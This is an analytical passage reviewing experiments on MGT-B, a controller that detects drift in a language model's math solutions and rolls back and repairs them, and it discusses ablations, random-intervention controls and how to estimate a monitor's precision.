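Ettifouri and colleagues tested MGT-B on a compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated three solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, with and without the controller. Accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, a gain of 1.67 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 2.80. The controller turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones.

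Both versions used the same random numbers, so solutions without an alarm were identical in both. All 81 changes in correctness therefore came from the 339 solutions with alarms. In the other 258 of these, about three-quarters, the repair did not change whether the answer was right.

The gain required only 5.14% more generated tokens, including those the controller deleted. But the number of solutions that ran out of tokens rose from 2 to 18. Generating five solutions and choosing the most common answer raised accuracy on the first set of solutions to 70.0%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as MGT-B.

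On Omni-MATH, the harder set, the controller got 249 of 1,500 solutions right, compared with 250 without it. It intervened in only 69 solutions, correcting two and spoiling three. On MATH-500, the net gain was 25 correct answers from 339 solutions with alarms, or about 7%. At that rate, 69 interventions would have added only about five correct answers. The null result mostly shows that the monitor rarely acted, and is only weak evidence about whether the repair works on harder problems.

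### Random interventions

Rewriting part of a solution can change the answer even if the alarm was meaningless. To test this, Ettifouri and colleagues applied the same repair at random, with frequency, positions and rollback lengths chosen to resemble MGT-B's behaviour on development problems. On MATH-500, this random version reached 54.60%, almost the same as with no intervention.

The comparison favours MGT-B but is flawed, because the random version intervened in only 9.4% of solutions and MGT-B in 22.6%. If the random version's roughly 141 interventions had helped at the same rate as MGT-B's, it would have gained about ten correct answers, but it lost two. The gap of about 12 answers suggests that the alarms contributed something, though with so few interventions it could still be due to chance.

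Even with equal rates, this control could not show that MGT-B restarts from the right place, because random interventions affect different solutions as well as different positions. If MGT-B mainly intervenes in solutions that are going badly, it has more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil, wherever it restarts. A better control would keep the same alarms and change only the restart point.

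### Whether the restart point matters

One ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of the system, comes close to that control. Ettifouri and colleagues ran each version on one solution per problem. All the versions in the table that use rollback acted on 107 solutions.

| After an alarm | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 276 |
| Located rollback, full repair | 281 |
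| Fixed rollback of 1,024 tokens | 284 |
| Rollback only | 270 |
| Rollback and lower temperature | 274 |
| Rollback and repetition penalty | 261 |
| Rollback and phrase blocking | 277 |

A fixed rollback did as well as a rollback to the located source of the alarm. A difference of three problems doesn't show that the fixed rollback is better, but there is no sign here that tracing the alarm to its source improved the answer. A monitor without resets also reached 281, with only 79 alarms.

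The two kinds of rollback may often have restarted from similar places. MGT-B deleted 317,312 tokens across all three sets of solutions. That is about 940 per solution with an alarm, which is close to 1,024, although some solutions had more than one rollback.

Restarting too early also does much less harm than restarting too late. Suppose an error begins at token 900 and the alarm comes at token 1,300. If the last reset is at token 1,000, the 64-token margin moves the restart back to token 936, and the error stays in the text. A fixed rollback restarts at token 276, which removes the error but makes the model rewrite about 620 sound tokens. An accurate estimate of the onset would save most of that work, but a slightly late one could leave the error in place. The lower limit of a confidence set would therefore be a better restart point than the single most probable onset.

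The results for the separate parts of the repair are hard to interpret. If the alarm signals that a particular continuation went wrong, rollback alone should help, because a fresh continuation might go better. But it solved six fewer problems than no intervention, a difference within the range of chance. Adding only the repetition penalty was clearly harmful, solving 20 fewer problems than the full repair. This may be because mathematics has to reuse the same symbols, but the full repair includes the same penalty. Ettifouri and colleagues call the intervention "composite and fragile" and propose testing several repairs on the same alarms and restart points.

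### The earlier controller on grade-school problems

The earlier controller by Ettifouri and colleagues did not try to locate where the drift began. After an alarm, it deleted a fixed number of tokens and changed how strictly the decoder excluded improbable candidates. If alarms continued, it inserted a sentence telling the model to re-check its previous step. The researchers tested it on 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

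| Model version | Accuracy without and with the controller | Answers corrected, spoiled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 68% to 72% | 11, 7 | 0.48 |
| Compressed | 63% to 69% | 10, 4 | 0.18 |

Neither gain is statistically significant. If the controller had no effect on accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. The controller also used 28% more tokens, and the study did not compare it with another way of using the extra tokens.

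These figures are weak evidence for targeted repair. Ettifouri and colleagues attribute the spoiled answers to the uncalibrated alarm, which went off on nearly every output and so intervened indiscriminately. The accuracy results therefore seem to come from a controller that rewrote almost everything. They measured the calibrated alarm by replaying it on outputs that no controller had changed, which tests detection but not repair.

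### What would have happened without the alarm

Once an operator acts on an alarm, no one can see how the original output would have ended. In the invented output with four alarms, an unsupported claim began at token 120. If the operator had stopped the model at the alarm at token 60, the text would contain only 60 sound tokens, and no one could have marked where the claim began. The text would look just like a healthy answer that a false alarm had interrupted.

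Records from a monitor in use can therefore be misleading. If the operator counts every stopped output as a failure prevented, a monitor that raises alarms at random will appear to have perfect precision. If the operator discards the stopped outputs, they can count the failures that the monitor missed but not those it caught. Studies such as De Negri and colleagues' avoid the problem by letting each output finish and then checking where the monitor would have raised alarms.

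The paired design of the MGT-B experiment also shows how each repaired solution would have ended without the repair, since each has an unmodified version generated with the same random numbers. The published totals show that at least 53 of the 339 solutions with alarms would have ended with a wrong answer, because the repair corrected them, and at least 28 with a right one. The totals don't show how the other 258 would have ended, so the share of alarms on solutions that were going to fail is between 16% and 92%. The unmodified solutions would give the exact share, but without labels for where errors begin, they couldn't show whether an alarm was early or late.

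Even a twin shows only one possible continuation. Suppose 30% of continuations from the alarm point would fail, compared with 5% for ordinary text. The twin will not fail 70% of the time, even though the alarm correctly identified a large increase in risk. To measure that risk, the operator has to generate many continuations from the same point, as Kavumba and colleagues did to train StreamGuard.

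An operator can collect similar evidence in normal use by letting the model finish after a randomly chosen share of alarms, hiding the text from the user if it might be harmful. If 60 of 100 such outputs failed, the estimated precision would be 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. Because the operator picks these alarms at random, the estimate also applies to the alarms that led to an intervention. Only the first alarm in each output should count, since any later ones would come from text written under the repair settings, for which the monitor isn't calibrated.
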